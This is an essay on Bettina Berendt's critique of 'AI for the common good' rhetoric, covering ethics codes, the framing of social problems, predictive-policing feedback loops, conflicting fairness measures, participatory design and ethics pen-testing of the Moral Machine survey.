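# Bettina Berendt's critique of "AI for good" and AI-ethics claims

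## What "AI for the common good" promises and leaves undefined

"AI for good", which researchers also call "AI for social good", refers to projects that apply artificial intelligence or data science to social aims such as health or education, usually with a charity or a public body. Several ethics codes for computing go further and call for AI to serve the common good, meaning what benefits a society as a whole. The computer scientist Bettina Berendt argues that these phrases leave open what is good, for whom, and who decided. Berendt still considers the aim noble and thinks it leads many researchers to act responsibly.

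Berendt works on data mining, privacy, discrimination and fairness, and was a professor of computer science at KU Leuven in Belgium until 2019. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Bettina Berendt*, the posts since then are Professor for Internet and Society at the Technical University of Berlin, visiting professor at Leuven, and director at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society. The institute's organisation chart (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025) lists Berendt as one of seven directors and as head of the group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics. Berendt first presented the argument about the common good in a keynote at a workshop in Tokyo in March 2017, then developed it in *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018), which the journal *Paladyn* accepted in October 2018 and published in 2019. The paper puts four lead questions to designers: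 what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays, and what side effects and dynamics follow. Berendt looks for traces of these questions in 99 conference contributions.

### How the ethics codes name their beneficiaries

Berendt starts with the wording of three codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, told its members to contribute to society and human well-being, and explained this as a concern for the quality of life of "all people". The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE, contains *General Principles* that give priority to "the maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment".

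The third code is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference on beneficial AI. Under Principle 14, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Principle 15, the prosperity that AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Under Principle 23, titled "Common Good", people should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

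These collectives differ in size. Taken alone, the phrase about one state or organisation rules out only the case of a single beneficiary; Berendt interprets it as a demand that giant internet companies should not get all the benefits. "All people" and "all humanity", taken literally, include everyone. "As many people as possible" lies somewhere in between, and nobody can tell where without knowing what counts as possible. That depends on a budget, a deadline, the languages and devices a team decides to support, and the losses it expects other people to accept. A team that fixes all of these first may reach very few people and still meet this standard.

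"Widely shared ethical ideals" is slightly more specific. Berendt finds candidates in Principle 11, which lists human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights arguably codifies such ideals already. But the principles include no method for handling conflicts between these ideals. For example, a system that traces infections may protect health but reduce privacy, and two people who value both can disagree about whether to build it. The wording also doesn't specify how benefits should be distributed, since all of humanity benefits whether everyone gains a little or a few people gain enormously and everyone else gains a little.

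This vagueness can be defended. The ACM revised its code in July 2018, for the first time since 1992 (ACM, 2018). During the drafting, commenters asked for definitions of "harm" and "public good". The drafters declined because social values change and because a professional should be able to reflect on what such terms mean in the case at hand. They did add one rule for conflicts between groups, which gives more attention and priority to the needs of the least advantaged. The older wording that Berendt quotes has no such rule. The defence is reasonable for a code that covers a whole profession, but it leaves each project to define the terms for itself.

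IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition*, the successor to the draft that Berendt read, repeats two of the draft's open-ended phrases, the hope of "empowering as many people as possible" and the demand that advances serve "all people". *Pillar of the Ethically Aligned Design Conceptual Framework*, an online guide, reproduces the passage.

Berendt also comments on Asilomar Principle 10, on value alignment, which says that designers should build highly autonomous systems so that the systems' goals and behaviour reliably match human values. The principle leaves open whether those goals come from the people who design, manufacture or use the machine, or from the machine itself. If they come from people, the principle is a rule of professional ethics, and one can ask which people chose the goals. If they come from the machine, the principle presupposes that a machine can have an ethics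 of its own, which philosophers dispute. Berendt leaves that dispute aside and writes only about the ethics of the humans involved.

### Good by problem area and by partner

In August 2018 Berendt searched the web for "AI for the Common Good" and found three texts. Two were white papers, one for the World Economic Forum and one from a consulting firm. Both focused on the threats from AI and did not explain what the common good was. The third was a news item about a United Nations summit. Berendt therefore turned to "AI for social good" and similar terms, which already had conferences and training programmes, and compared how the organisers described their field.

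The oldest of the four initiatives Berendt chose is Data Science for Social Good, a summer programme that has trained young data scientists since 2013. Its organisers describe projects "with social impact" in education, health, energy and transportation, done in close work with governments and nonprofits. Berendt points out that social impact by itself excludes very little, since search engines, large social networks and state surveillance programmes have plenty of it. The list of areas and the kind of partner define the projects more narrowly. The kind of partner also matters because governments and nonprofits are likely to set a project's goals and often control the data.

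The SoGood workshop series, attached to a European machine-learning conference, also worked from a list, which included disaster relief, access to water and data journalism. Its organisers welcomed commercial projects if social good was the main focus. The organisers of a 2017 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked for work on societal challenges that the AI community had neglected. Another call for papers that Berendt quotes was open to "almost any real-world problem" that matters for society's benefit and that AI techniques could solve. Under that last condition, whether a social problem belongs to the field depends partly on the techniques available. The UN's AI for Good Global Summit took its aims from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's list of 17 aims such as "no poverty" and "zero hunger".

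Berendt notes that in all these descriptions, the people who are supposed to benefit from the AI generally do not pay for it. No market price can therefore indicate what it is worth, and "the social good" becomes the indicator instead. The paper makes this argument only briefly, and an example helps explain it. A firm that sells a product learns roughly from its customers whether they value it. When a public agency commissions a system for unemployed people, its payment shows how much the agency values the system, but not whether the unemployed people do. Prices are a bad measure of need among people with little money, which is a large part of why charities and governments step in. Still, a customer can refuse to buy, while a person whom somebody else has named as a beneficiary has no such simple way to disagree.

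Berendt uses healthcare as a test case. Medicine can be a profitable business, and work labelled "for good" seems to be about bringing medicine to more of society. Berendt takes history to suggest that this requires some national insurance scheme based on solidarity. It is therefore unclear whether a better diagnostic method is already "AI for good", or becomes so only once poorer patients have a way to get it. Berendt leaves the question open and expects the field to take it up.

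### Four conceptions of the common good

Berendt draws on the philosopher Waheed Hussain, who defines the common good as certain interests that members of a political community share, together with the facilities that serve those interests. A facility can be natural, like clean air, or built, like a hospital, but the most important ones are social institutions and practices, such as a system of private property. Under this definition, AI can only be a facility or part of one, so calling it good presupposes an interest that it serves.

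Two distinctions from this literature matter for Berendt's argument. To illustrate both, suppose a town has money to improve its bus service and wants the new timetable to serve the common good.

- On a **substantive** conception, somebody first lists what is good for the town: a bus to the clinic every half hour, say, and less car traffic. A timetable is good if it delivers the items on the list.
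- On a **procedural** conception, the town first settles how to decide. It might hold open hearings and then let the elected council vote. Nobody needs to know beforehand which timetable will come out.
- On a **communal** conception, the interests that count are those that people have as citizens of the town. Everyone, car owners included, has an interest in a town whose residents can all get to the school, the courthouse and the polling station.
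- On a **distributive** conception, residents belong to groups that want different things from the same few buses. Night-shift nurses want a service at five in the morning and pensioners want one at noon, so the town needs a principle for dividing the buses, such as helping the worst-served district first.

The first two conceptions differ over how a town learns what its common good is, and the last two differ over whose interests it includes, so a town can combine them. For example, it could use hearings and a vote to choose a principle for dividing the buses.

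Berendt distrusts purely substantive accounts for two reasons. The first is logical: people who call a value "substantive" mean that it stands on its own and needs no justification, yet it has this status only because a speaker has given it that status, and anyone can challenge the value by refusing to go along. The second is historical: the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century all professed to act for some common good, and Berendt quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's verdict that the attempt to make heaven on earth "invariably produces hell". Both reasons count against exempting a list of values from argument, though neither shows that any particular list is wrong. The historical reason is strongest when the people who wrote the list also hold power over the people it affects.

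Berendt concedes that procedures also have a weakness, which Popper called the paradox of tolerance. A society that tolerates everything also tolerates people who want to end tolerance, and they may succeed. For example, a majority in the town could use a regular vote to bar one district from all future hearings. Proceduralists therefore build in some fixed content. They may restrict the debate, so that citizens must treat each other as equals and offer only reasons that everyone else could accept. Or they may turn to law, as in "militant democracy", the idea that a democracy may, and sometimes must, use legal means to protect itself against those who would abolish it, for instance through constitutional clauses that no majority can repeal.

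Berendt's position is therefore mixed. It relies mainly on procedures, supported by a few substantive commitments, including basic rights. It leaves open who should choose those commitments and how to keep them few. Berendt also sets aside the question of who belongs to the relevant society, because "for Good" initiatives give it less attention. This is a considerable omission for projects that a team in one country designs for people in another.

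### The UN summit's aim in 2025 and 2026

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, organises the AI for Good Global Summit, which has grown considerably since Berendt read its programme. In 2018 the summit's stated goal was to use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals. The list was substantive and had the advantage that governments had agreed on it.

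In 2025 two descriptions of the AI for Good summit's purpose were in use. *AI for Good Global Summit 2025*, a notice from the sustainable-development institute IISD, kept the older one, which was to promote practical applications of AI that speed progress towards the development goals. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, an ITU report on the same summit, described the mission as to "unlock AI's potential to serve humanity" by building skills, standards and partnerships. ITU used "serve humanity" again in *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026). As the organisers had in 2018, it spelled out the phrase with a list of areas (healthcare, education, food security, disaster risk, misinformation) and a list of partners, from some 50 UN bodies to Microsoft. CADE's event listing, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, still gives the development goals as part of the purpose. But "serve humanity"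 is less definite than "zero hunger", so Berendt's complaint about undefined terms applies more strongly to the present mission statement than to the one she read.

In *Together for AI for Good*, her opening speech as ITU secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2026) called on people to steer AI "toward the common good" but did not define the phrase. She described technical standards as the way to build a value into how AI operates, which leaves open whose value it is. One project in the speech was far more definite, at least about whom it was for. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a speech-recognition system for health questionnaires in Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices.

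There is more to report on procedure than in 2018. The summit now directly follows a UN dialogue on AI governance that is open to every member state, and ITU counts civil society and young people among its participants. In July 2026 the summit also gained a standing body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) puts the founding members at more than 40, including heads of state and government, company executives and heads of UN agencies. The commission's chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. According to ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, the members will consider unintended consequences and the concentration of computing power, which covers some of the side effects that Berendt wants designers to ask about. But presidents and chief executives are far removed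 from the affected groups, the people whose lives a system changes whether or not anyone consulted them. The same gap appears on ITU's web page *About us*, which promises to connect AI innovators with "problem owners", a term that can mean a ministry or an agency even when other people live with the problem.

The same page carries a remark by Björn Ulvaeus, the ABBA songwriter and president of a confederation of authors' societies, who told the summit that its title contains the question "Good for whom?" Ulvaeus answered on behalf of the people whose work goes into AI systems. On his account, a technology is good when they consent to it and share in what it creates. His answer is substantive, but a patient or a farmer might well have given a different one.

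## How a social problem is turned into a technical task

Most projects "for good" start from something a society lacks or suffers from. The team calls this a problem and looks for a technique that could help. Berendt examines this step with an invented example, "the drug problem", which combines uses of data analysis from several settings to avoid singling out any real project. She applies the paper's four lead questions to it, beginning with what the problem is.

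### Rival definitions of "the drug problem"

People who agree that there is a drug problem may disagree about what the problem is. Berendt lists seven possible answers: people use drugs; people sell them; certain people, such as the poor or black people, use them; users commit crimes; users become homeless or ill; users die early; and there aren't enough drugs available. An addict in withdrawal might give the last answer, but at other times might worry more about dying. Governments have acted on several of the other six.

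- If the problem is that people use and sell drugs, a government can try to stop both. In the Philippines, the campaign that began in 2016 under President Duterte did so by killing dealers and users. The United States relied on prison. Some countries do not prosecute people for owning small quantities, and so concentrate on the selling.
- If the problem is that certain people use drugs, the law can punish their drugs more severely. Critics see this behind the US penalties for crack cocaine, traditionally linked with poor and black users, which were far heavier than those for the powder cocaine more common among affluent white users.
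- If the problem is that users steal to pay for heroin, or fall ill, doctors can prescribe methadone as a substitute and insurers can cover it.
- If the problem is that users die, a health service can accept that people will sometimes overdose and concentrate on keeping them alive.

These remedies can work against each other. For example, a drug user who fears arrest may not call an ambulance for a friend, so a policy meant to reduce drug use can lead to deaths.

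It therefore matters who chooses the definition. Several ethics codes tell designers to consult the people a system will affect, but those people differ in their power to object. Berendt mentions drug users in prison, who have little opportunity to make their views known. People in Colombia who live with cartel violence may not count at all if the "society" is a Western country that consumes the drugs.

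An engineer cannot work with all seven definitions at once. In engineering, solving a problem means moving from one well-defined state to another, and a machine-learning system also needs accessible data and an exact quantity to maximise. However many people a team consults, somebody has to turn their answers into that quantity, which involves assumptions that are hard or impossible to formalise. Berendt worries most that people then forget the choice could have gone differently and treat the result as the truth.

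Berendt would replace the words "problem" and "solution" with narrower ones, such as "the task to be done". Software can perform the task of deciding where police should patrol, and describing it that way doesn't imply that the software solves the drug problem. The change of wording is easy and makes it harder to exaggerate. It does not affect who picks the task, though, and a team could still describe a badly chosen task in modest language.

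### Framing and the belief that more knowledge is better

By the time a designer chooses a definition of a problem, politicians and the media have usually framed it, stressing some aspects and hiding others. Berendt's example is the "War on Drugs", which President Nixon launched in 1969. In this frame, drug-taking is the problem and arrests are part of the solution. The journalist Dan Baum later published a different account from one of Nixon's advisers, who said that the White House saw black people and the antiwar left as its enemies and used drug laws to disrupt their communities. On that account, the existence of these groups was the problem and the War on Drugs was the solution. Other Nixon aides disputed the story, but Berendt's argument does not depend on it. A designer who adopts the usual frame will never consider the alternative.

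AI can strengthen an existing frame. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, learn from past associations and so tend to show users more of the same. Framing also affects how a team makes decisions. Berendt cites Linnet Taylor's work on a procedure in which a team listed the possible harms of sharing data in general terms, then weighed them against specific benefits in the case at hand. The procedure seemed always to favour sharing, presumably because a vague harm looks small beside a concrete benefit.

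Most of these projects produce knowledge for somebody else to act on, such as a forecast or a risk score. Berendt thinks the field overrates such knowledge. Nearly all drug users, for example, already know that drugs damage their health, but an addict will take them anyway when the opportunity arises. Some apps for people with addictions therefore focus less on informing them and more on building support groups.

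Knowledge that does have an effect can also do harm. It can make people responsible for tasks they lack the time or money to do, and bioethics recognises a right not to know certain things about oneself. Gathering knowledge is also risky. If researchers mine social networks to study drug use and the data leak, others could infer who takes drugs and damage reputations, or aim advertising at vulnerable people. Such attempts at manipulation may be harmful even when the inferences are wrong. Berendt proposes a rule of parsimony, which is to obtain only the knowledge that the task requires.

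### Scotland's naloxone programme

In Berendt's favourable example, the problem is the early deaths of drug users. The risk of overdose is especially high just after a prison sentence, most probably because people lose their tolerance while they take fewer drugs. Earlier research on men who left Scottish prisons in 1996–99 found that their risk of drug-related death was seven times higher in the first fortnight after release. In January 2011 Scotland started a national programme that offered people at risk 10 to 15 minutes of training and a kit containing naloxone, a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose.

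In *Effectiveness of Scotland's National Naloxone Programme for reducing opioid‐related deaths*, Bird, McAuley and colleagues (2016) compared the years before and after the programme began. In 2006–10, 193 of 1,970 opioid-related deaths (9.8%) occurred within four weeks of leaving prison, compared with 76 of 1,212 (6.3%) in 2011–13. The researchers estimated that there were 42 fewer such deaths than expected, for less than £225,000 in prescription costs. Data analysis had shown who was in danger and when, and was later used to measure the result, but the remedy was a naloxone syringe and a short lesson. Berendt wants data scientists to be ready for such a background role.

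Berendt's summary of this case needs two corrections. She writes that the researchers handed out the kits, but they evaluated a government scheme. She also writes that the number of deaths fell, but this is true only of deaths soon after release from prison, which fell from about 39 a year to 25. Total opioid-related deaths stayed at around 400 a year.

The comparison was not a randomised trial either. A law against short prison sentences took effect a month after the programme began, and Bird and colleagues could not entirely rule out its influence. Later evidence supports the programme. According to *A scoping review of factors that influence opioid overdose prevention*, a follow-up found that the share of deaths occurring soon after release from prison had fallen to 5% by 2016. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* describes a Massachusetts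 study in which overdose death rates were 27% lower in communities with some naloxone training, and 46% lower in those with more, than in communities with none.

None of this ended Scotland's drug problem under this definition or any of the others. National Records of Scotland, in *Drug-related deaths in Scotland, 2024* (2025), counted 1,017 drug misuse deaths in 2024, down from a peak in 2020. The Morning Star reported that police figures for suspected drug deaths rose from 1,065 in 2024 to 1,146 in 2025.

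### The feedback loop in predictive policing

Berendt's main example of side effects and dynamics is predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crimes will occur or who will commit them. Suppose two districts have equal drug use, but the police have recorded 60 arrests in the northern one and 40 in the southern one, perhaps because they used to patrol the north more. Each week the software sends the patrols to the district with the higher record, where they make ten arrests. After four weeks the records stand at 100 and 40, and the north's share of recorded arrests has grown from 60% to 71%, though drug use is the same in both districts. The software also appears to work because the patrols find offenders wherever it sends them, but they would have found just as many in the south.

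These numbers are invented, but researchers have found the same pattern with a real product. As *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts, Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that the PredPol software would mark predominantly black neighbourhoods as hotspots, and new arrests there would then become training data. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) used a mathematical model to prove why this loop occurs. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but cannot remove it. If the police change the data they feed into the software, the loop disappears and the software learns the true crime rates. Berendt calls this line of research promising because it could also reveal cases in districts where they at first seem less likely. One can infer that the loop is strongest for offences such as drug possession,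 which police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for burglary, which victims report.

Predictive policing remains common and disputed. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK police forces used predictive systems. Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech* reports that Amnesty counted at least 33 forces, 32 of which had used predictions about places, and that Amnesty wants a ban.

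The British government decided to expand the practice. In August 2025 its *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a crime map of England and Wales, with £4 million for prototypes and full operation planned by 2030. The map is to cover knife crime, theft and anti-social behaviour, using data from police, councils and social services. The announcement includes a warning from the head of the charity St Giles that some communities risk being unfairly profiled.

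The UK government's June 2026 factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes a new national centre, PoliceAI, and a planned public register of the tools that forces use. Crime prediction is not among the centre's listed priorities for its first year. The centre will test tools for accuracy and bias, but chief officers will make the ethical judgement on whether to use them. Campaigners have tried to involve the public. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* advertised town halls on crime prediction in three English cities for September and October 2026.

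In the United States, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) takes a more favourable view. It treats forecasts about places as an extension of "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to the few places where crime is concentrated. Hot spots policing has strong evidence behind it, though the results of the forecasting itself are mixed. This is compatible with the loop, since extra patrols may well reduce crime where they go while the arrest records may still be a poor guide to where they should go. The loop does not describe every kind of prediction. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a report that US Border Patrol units were analysing people's financial records to choose which drivers local police should stop. Those forecasts concern individuals, so the objections to them are mainly about privacy and suspicion without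 evidence.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

A police force or court that knows about such biases may want to make its software fair. Berendt points out that a technical correction commits the software to one formal definition of fairness and may violate others. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The manufacturer replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

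Both were right about the data. As Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), four quantities are tied together in every group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
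- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labels high-risk.

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool labels 400 of them high-risk. Those 400 are 80% of all high-risk labels, so the other 100 go to people who do not reoffend. This gives a false-positive rate of 20% (100 of 500). In the group with a base rate of 0.2, the tool correctly labels 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800 people, a false-positive rate of 5%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get the damaging label in the first group as in the second, even though the label is equally reliable in both.

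Better programming alone cannot fix this unless the predictions become perfect or the base rates become equal. To bring the higher false positive rate down to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8, the tool would have to miss 80% of the reoffenders in that group. In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once the label meant the same for both groups. The choice between the measures depends on which error is worse and who should bear it. Chouldechova therefore calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The base rates are also questionable, because a record of reoffending that relies on arrests will partly reflect where the police were looking.

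Berendt found a similar difficulty in language models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021; conference version 2022), written with Pieter Delobelle, Ewoenam Tokpo and Toon Calders, compared the available measures of bias. Many were incompatible with each other, and their results depended on choices such as the wording of the test sentences. The models tested, such as BERT, are now old, so the study provides little evidence about bias in current systems, but it remains a good example of how a claim that a model is "less biased" can depend on the measure used.

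*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophy chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, describes fairness as an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people may agree on it in the abstract and still disagree about what it requires. Most formal measures concern how a system distributes things, such as jobs or errors, among groups. A relational view adds another option by focusing instead on how a system treats people. The chapter's examples include airport body scanners that recognise only men and women and so fail to recognise some travellers, a problem that comparing error rates between men and women would not reveal.

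### Solutionism and the use of engineering

Berendt summarises the difference between the two kinds of problem in a table, given here in slightly simpler words.

| | Solving an engineering problem | Dealing with a social problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | well defined | often involves ethical dilemmas without a resolution; people keep renegotiating it |
| Method | can be a black box | must be fair, transparent and accountable |
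| Parts | separate modules | usually depend on each other |
| Delegation | possible in full | at least some participation needed |
| Ethics codes | fixed rules, often a burdensome afterthought | guidelines and starting points |
| Outcome | a solution | sometimes only a way of living with the problem |

The critic Evgeny Morozov uses the word "solutionism" for the belief that every difficulty has a benign and usually technological solution. In these terms, a solutionist team treats a problem from the right-hand column as if it belonged in the left. The designers of the patrol software do this when they treat arrests as a well-defined goal and ignore how patrols change the record. The contrast between the columns is somewhat too neat, since engineers also deal with interdependent parts and disputed goals when they build a dam or an airport, but it gives a team a quick way to check its assumptions.

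Berendt values the engineering approach for its clarity and explicitness. The Scottish evaluation illustrates why. Drug deaths had been rising for a decade, so a simple count could have hidden any benefit from naloxone. The evaluators therefore chose one narrow measure, the share of opioid deaths within four weeks of leaving prison, and worked out how many years of data they would need. Without such a definition, they could not have shown much. They avoided solutionism by describing the result as an effect on that measure and warning against generalising from it.

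### The survey of 99 conference contributions

Competent computer scientists may already know all this. To find out whether the knowledge shows in practice, Berendt read 99 contributions from four venues and checked each for explicit information on the four lead questions. Of these contributions, 24 came from the Data Science for Social Good Conference 2017, 4 from the SoGood workshop of 2017, 15 from the 2017 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 56 from the AI for Good Global Summit of May 2018.

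The vast majority of contributions had one social goal and one computational goal, and did not discuss whether either could have been different. Most teams took the problem definition from a partner outside the university, such as a city council or health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one contribution, on preventing domestic violence, described a process in which several stakeholders helped define the technical problem. Another mentioned that its partners had followed such a process. Two more noted a conflict of interests, but one pursued only one side's interests and the other left the decision to the device's owner.

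The contributions did better on knowledge. Eleven went beyond analysis to a specific intervention, such as an app to encourage cycling to work. Only one, about a fund in Atlanta meant to protect residents from displacement, considered dynamics. It discussed how its findings and the resulting policies might affect each other and the people who applied for money.

Berendt acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The coding was simple and exploratory, and Berendt planned to use a codebook and additional coders in future work. Many texts were short, and academic publishing rewards a smooth story, so a team may have debated several definitions and reported only one. The summit material was mostly slides, but the two rarest findings both came from the Data Science for Social Good Conference, so without the summit the result would still be one in 43 for each.

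A more serious difficulty is that the venues promised "social good", not the common good. A project for poultry farmers in Africa can reasonably concentrate on those farmers without negotiating a goal for everyone. Researchers who depend on a partner for data may also hesitate to question its view of the problem, so they could have been aware of other views without writing about them. The survey therefore supports only the claim that authors at these venues in 2017 and 2018 seldom wrote about alternative goals, conflicting interests or feedback. Berendt expected interviews with project members to reveal more about what the teams had considered.

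## Checklists, participation and ethics pen-testing

Many guidelines on AI ethics come with a checklist. In 2019 the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published a draft checklist of 127 questions for teams that build AI systems. In *(De)constructing ethics for autonomous cars*, Berendt (2020) counted 121 yes-or-no questions, one multiple-choice question and only five open questions. She expected the final numbers to change because the group was still taking comments on the draft.

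One question began "Did you assess the broader societal impact of the AI system's use" and went on to mention people other than the users. A team could truthfully answer yes after a short conversation, but it would take more thought to say who those people are and what each of them could lose. Berendt suspects that closed questions lead designers to tick boxes and confirm that their design is fine, but adds that this needs testing. The count covers only the wording of the questions, and a team may do weeks of work before ticking a box or write two empty sentences under an open question. Berendt would keep checklists, since they remind designers of typical mistakes, and add methods that make designers think harder about the context.

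### Asking the people affected

One such method is to consult the affected groups, which Berendt calls a necessary condition for designing systems that further the common good. As the drug example showed, consultation is not sufficient. Some groups, such as prisoners, are hard to hear from, and somebody must still turn the answers into a formal task.

Berendt helped run a consultation of this kind on software that public employment agencies use to assess jobseekers. *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that agencies have mostly built these tools without involving unemployed people. In Poland, officials thought that jobseekers who knew how the profiling worked would make it harder to deliver efficiently. Polish staff could overrule the software but accepted its profile in 99.4% of cases.

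The researchers first held an online workshop in May 2021, where academics, developers, civil-society groups and people from the public sector compared two systems. The Dutch Work Profiler uses a questionnaire to predict whether someone will find work within 12 months, and selects who gets an in-person appointment. The Austrian system, AMAS, uses existing administrative data to indicate whether a person should receive money for retraining. Participants preferred the Dutch design, but nobody in the discussion could speak as a jobseeker.

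In October 2021 the researchers therefore met 13 unemployed migrants in Berlin, most of them refugees. The participants discussed their experiences in small groups, drew the services they wanted onto poster-sized screenshots of the agency's website, and reviewed a translation of the Dutch questionnaire. They also played consultants who had to argue for new services. The researchers coded the transcripts and drawings and identified three wishes: human contact, genuine guidance, and to be seen as a whole person. One woman with a university degree said the agency had offered her supermarket jobs.

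Most participants did not object to profiling as long as it helped them find their way and was not used to pressure them or deny them support. One expected a low score to be demotivating, while another thought they could learn from it. Scott and colleagues had set out to study the design of algorithms, but they concluded that better software could not meet these needs while agencies saw their main job as rationing money and places. The agencies' role would have to change first. The consultation had changed the definition of the problem, and the teams in Berendt's survey of 99 contributions rarely reported such a change.

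Berendt and Scott returned to the subject in *"We try to empower them"* (2023), subtitled *Exploring Future Technologies to Support Migrant Jobseekers* on researchportal.be's *Bettina Berendt* page.

Mona Sloane and colleagues object in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that participation can also be cosmetic. An agency could hold a workshop and then build what it had already planned. The Berlin workshop went further, since the jobseekers' answers changed the researchers' conclusions. But it was part of a student-led research project, which could pay each participant only €25 and had no power to commit the employment agency to anything. The researchers had also found the participants through a training course that the agency was paying for, so people it had refused such funding were missing. The researchers themselves reduced a day of conversation to three wishes and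 then to three design recommendations. To judge whether a consultation was cosmetic, a reader could ask whether the participants were able to change or stop the project, and who wrote up what they said.

### How an ethics pen-test works

Berendt's own proposal borrows from computer security. In a penetration test, or pen-test, the owner of a computer system authorises people to attack it and report the weaknesses they find. The owner would normally treat such people as enemies, but here welcomes even their successes. Ethics pen-testing applies this to a design's claim to do good. Take the software that decides where police should patrol for drugs:

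1. The designers choose what to expose. This can be a finished system, a plan, or a method for deciding which values to build in.
2. They invite outsiders to attack it, including representatives of affected groups. For the patrol software these might be residents of a heavily policed district, a charity for drug users and a criminologist.
3. The outsiders ask the four lead questions and try to demonstrate how the system could damage some relevant idea of the good. The criminologist might simulate a month of patrols and demonstrate the feedback loop in the arrest records. A resident might ask why the city is planning patrols when it could be paying for treatment.
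4. The designers use the results to improve the design. They cannot hope to pass every test, because no system is completely good, just as no system is completely secure.

The criminologist's attack has a technical answer, but the resident's doesn't because it concerns whether to build the software at all. Berendt gives no rule for who decides which criticisms count, or for when a team should give up a project.

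Berendt and colleagues had already sketched a way to organise such pen-testing sessions in 2013, called "tool clinics", to bring several perspectives to privacy research and design. Constructive technology assessment, an older approach, also invites friendly criticism from several sides, and Berendt leaves open how much pen-testing differs from it. Berendt considers two features of pen-testing distinctive, namely the lead questions, which address problems specific to AI, and the appeal to a field that tends to look for confirmation.

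Berendt acknowledges that the comparison with security testing fails at an important point. When a tester reads a bank's customer files without a password, the tester and the bank agree that the bank's security is broken. But an ethics tester may call a system broken because it violates a goal that its designer never accepted. A resident may consider police patrol software a failure if it leads to more arrests of drug users, while the police may count those arrests as a success.

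People at Berendt's early talks also objected that testers would seem to be nagging and designers would feel their good intentions were under attack. Berendt answers that researchers must take ethical quality as seriously as engineering quality, and see it as a matter of professional skill, not personal virtue. This may spare designers' feelings, but two thoroughly professional people can still want different things from a police force. A pen-test can reveal such a disagreement, but some other procedure has to settle it.

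### The Moral Machine trial

In 2019 Berendt tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues had published in *Nature* the year before. Respondents saw drawings of a self-driving car about to crash and had to choose who would die, for example passengers or pedestrians, or old people or young ones. The survey collected nearly 40 million decisions. Respondents clearly preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. Awad and colleagues regarded the survey's method and results as a possible basis for the ethics of such cars.

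Berendt tested the survey rather than a car because testing a car would require knowing which values it should follow, and the survey was a method for finding that out. Four academic audiences took part between May and July 2019: a conference in Edmonton, a workshop in Pisa, a summer school in Ghent, and a meeting of VeriLearn, the research project that funded the development of ethics pen-testing. Each had between 12 and about 40 people. Berendt introduced the four lead questions (the VeriLearn group already knew the idea), showed a sample dilemma and the results, and asked for hidden assumptions and flaws. She counted Awad and colleagues as a fifth group, using limitations they had stated in their article. She then sorted the 27 remarks.

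| Lead question | Remarks | Example, in simpler words |
|---|---|---|
| What the problem is | 13 | The cars should have a speed limit. |
| Who defines it | 8 | The main stakeholder is a paying customer. |
| What side effects and dynamics follow | 3 | People will think about this kind of scenario and not about alternatives. |
| What role knowledge plays | 3 | A badly set threshold can make a car mistake a person for an object. |

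Somebody in Edmonton asked, "Why not public transport?" The survey assumes people use private cars and covers only whom those cars should hit. If the problem is too many cars, a city can run more buses to reduce crashes, and therefore dilemmas. To support this point, Berendt cites research on the rise in US road deaths after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many people drove instead of flying. This evidence is indirect because it compares cars with planes. Buses can also hit people, so running more of them would make the dilemma rarer without resolving it.

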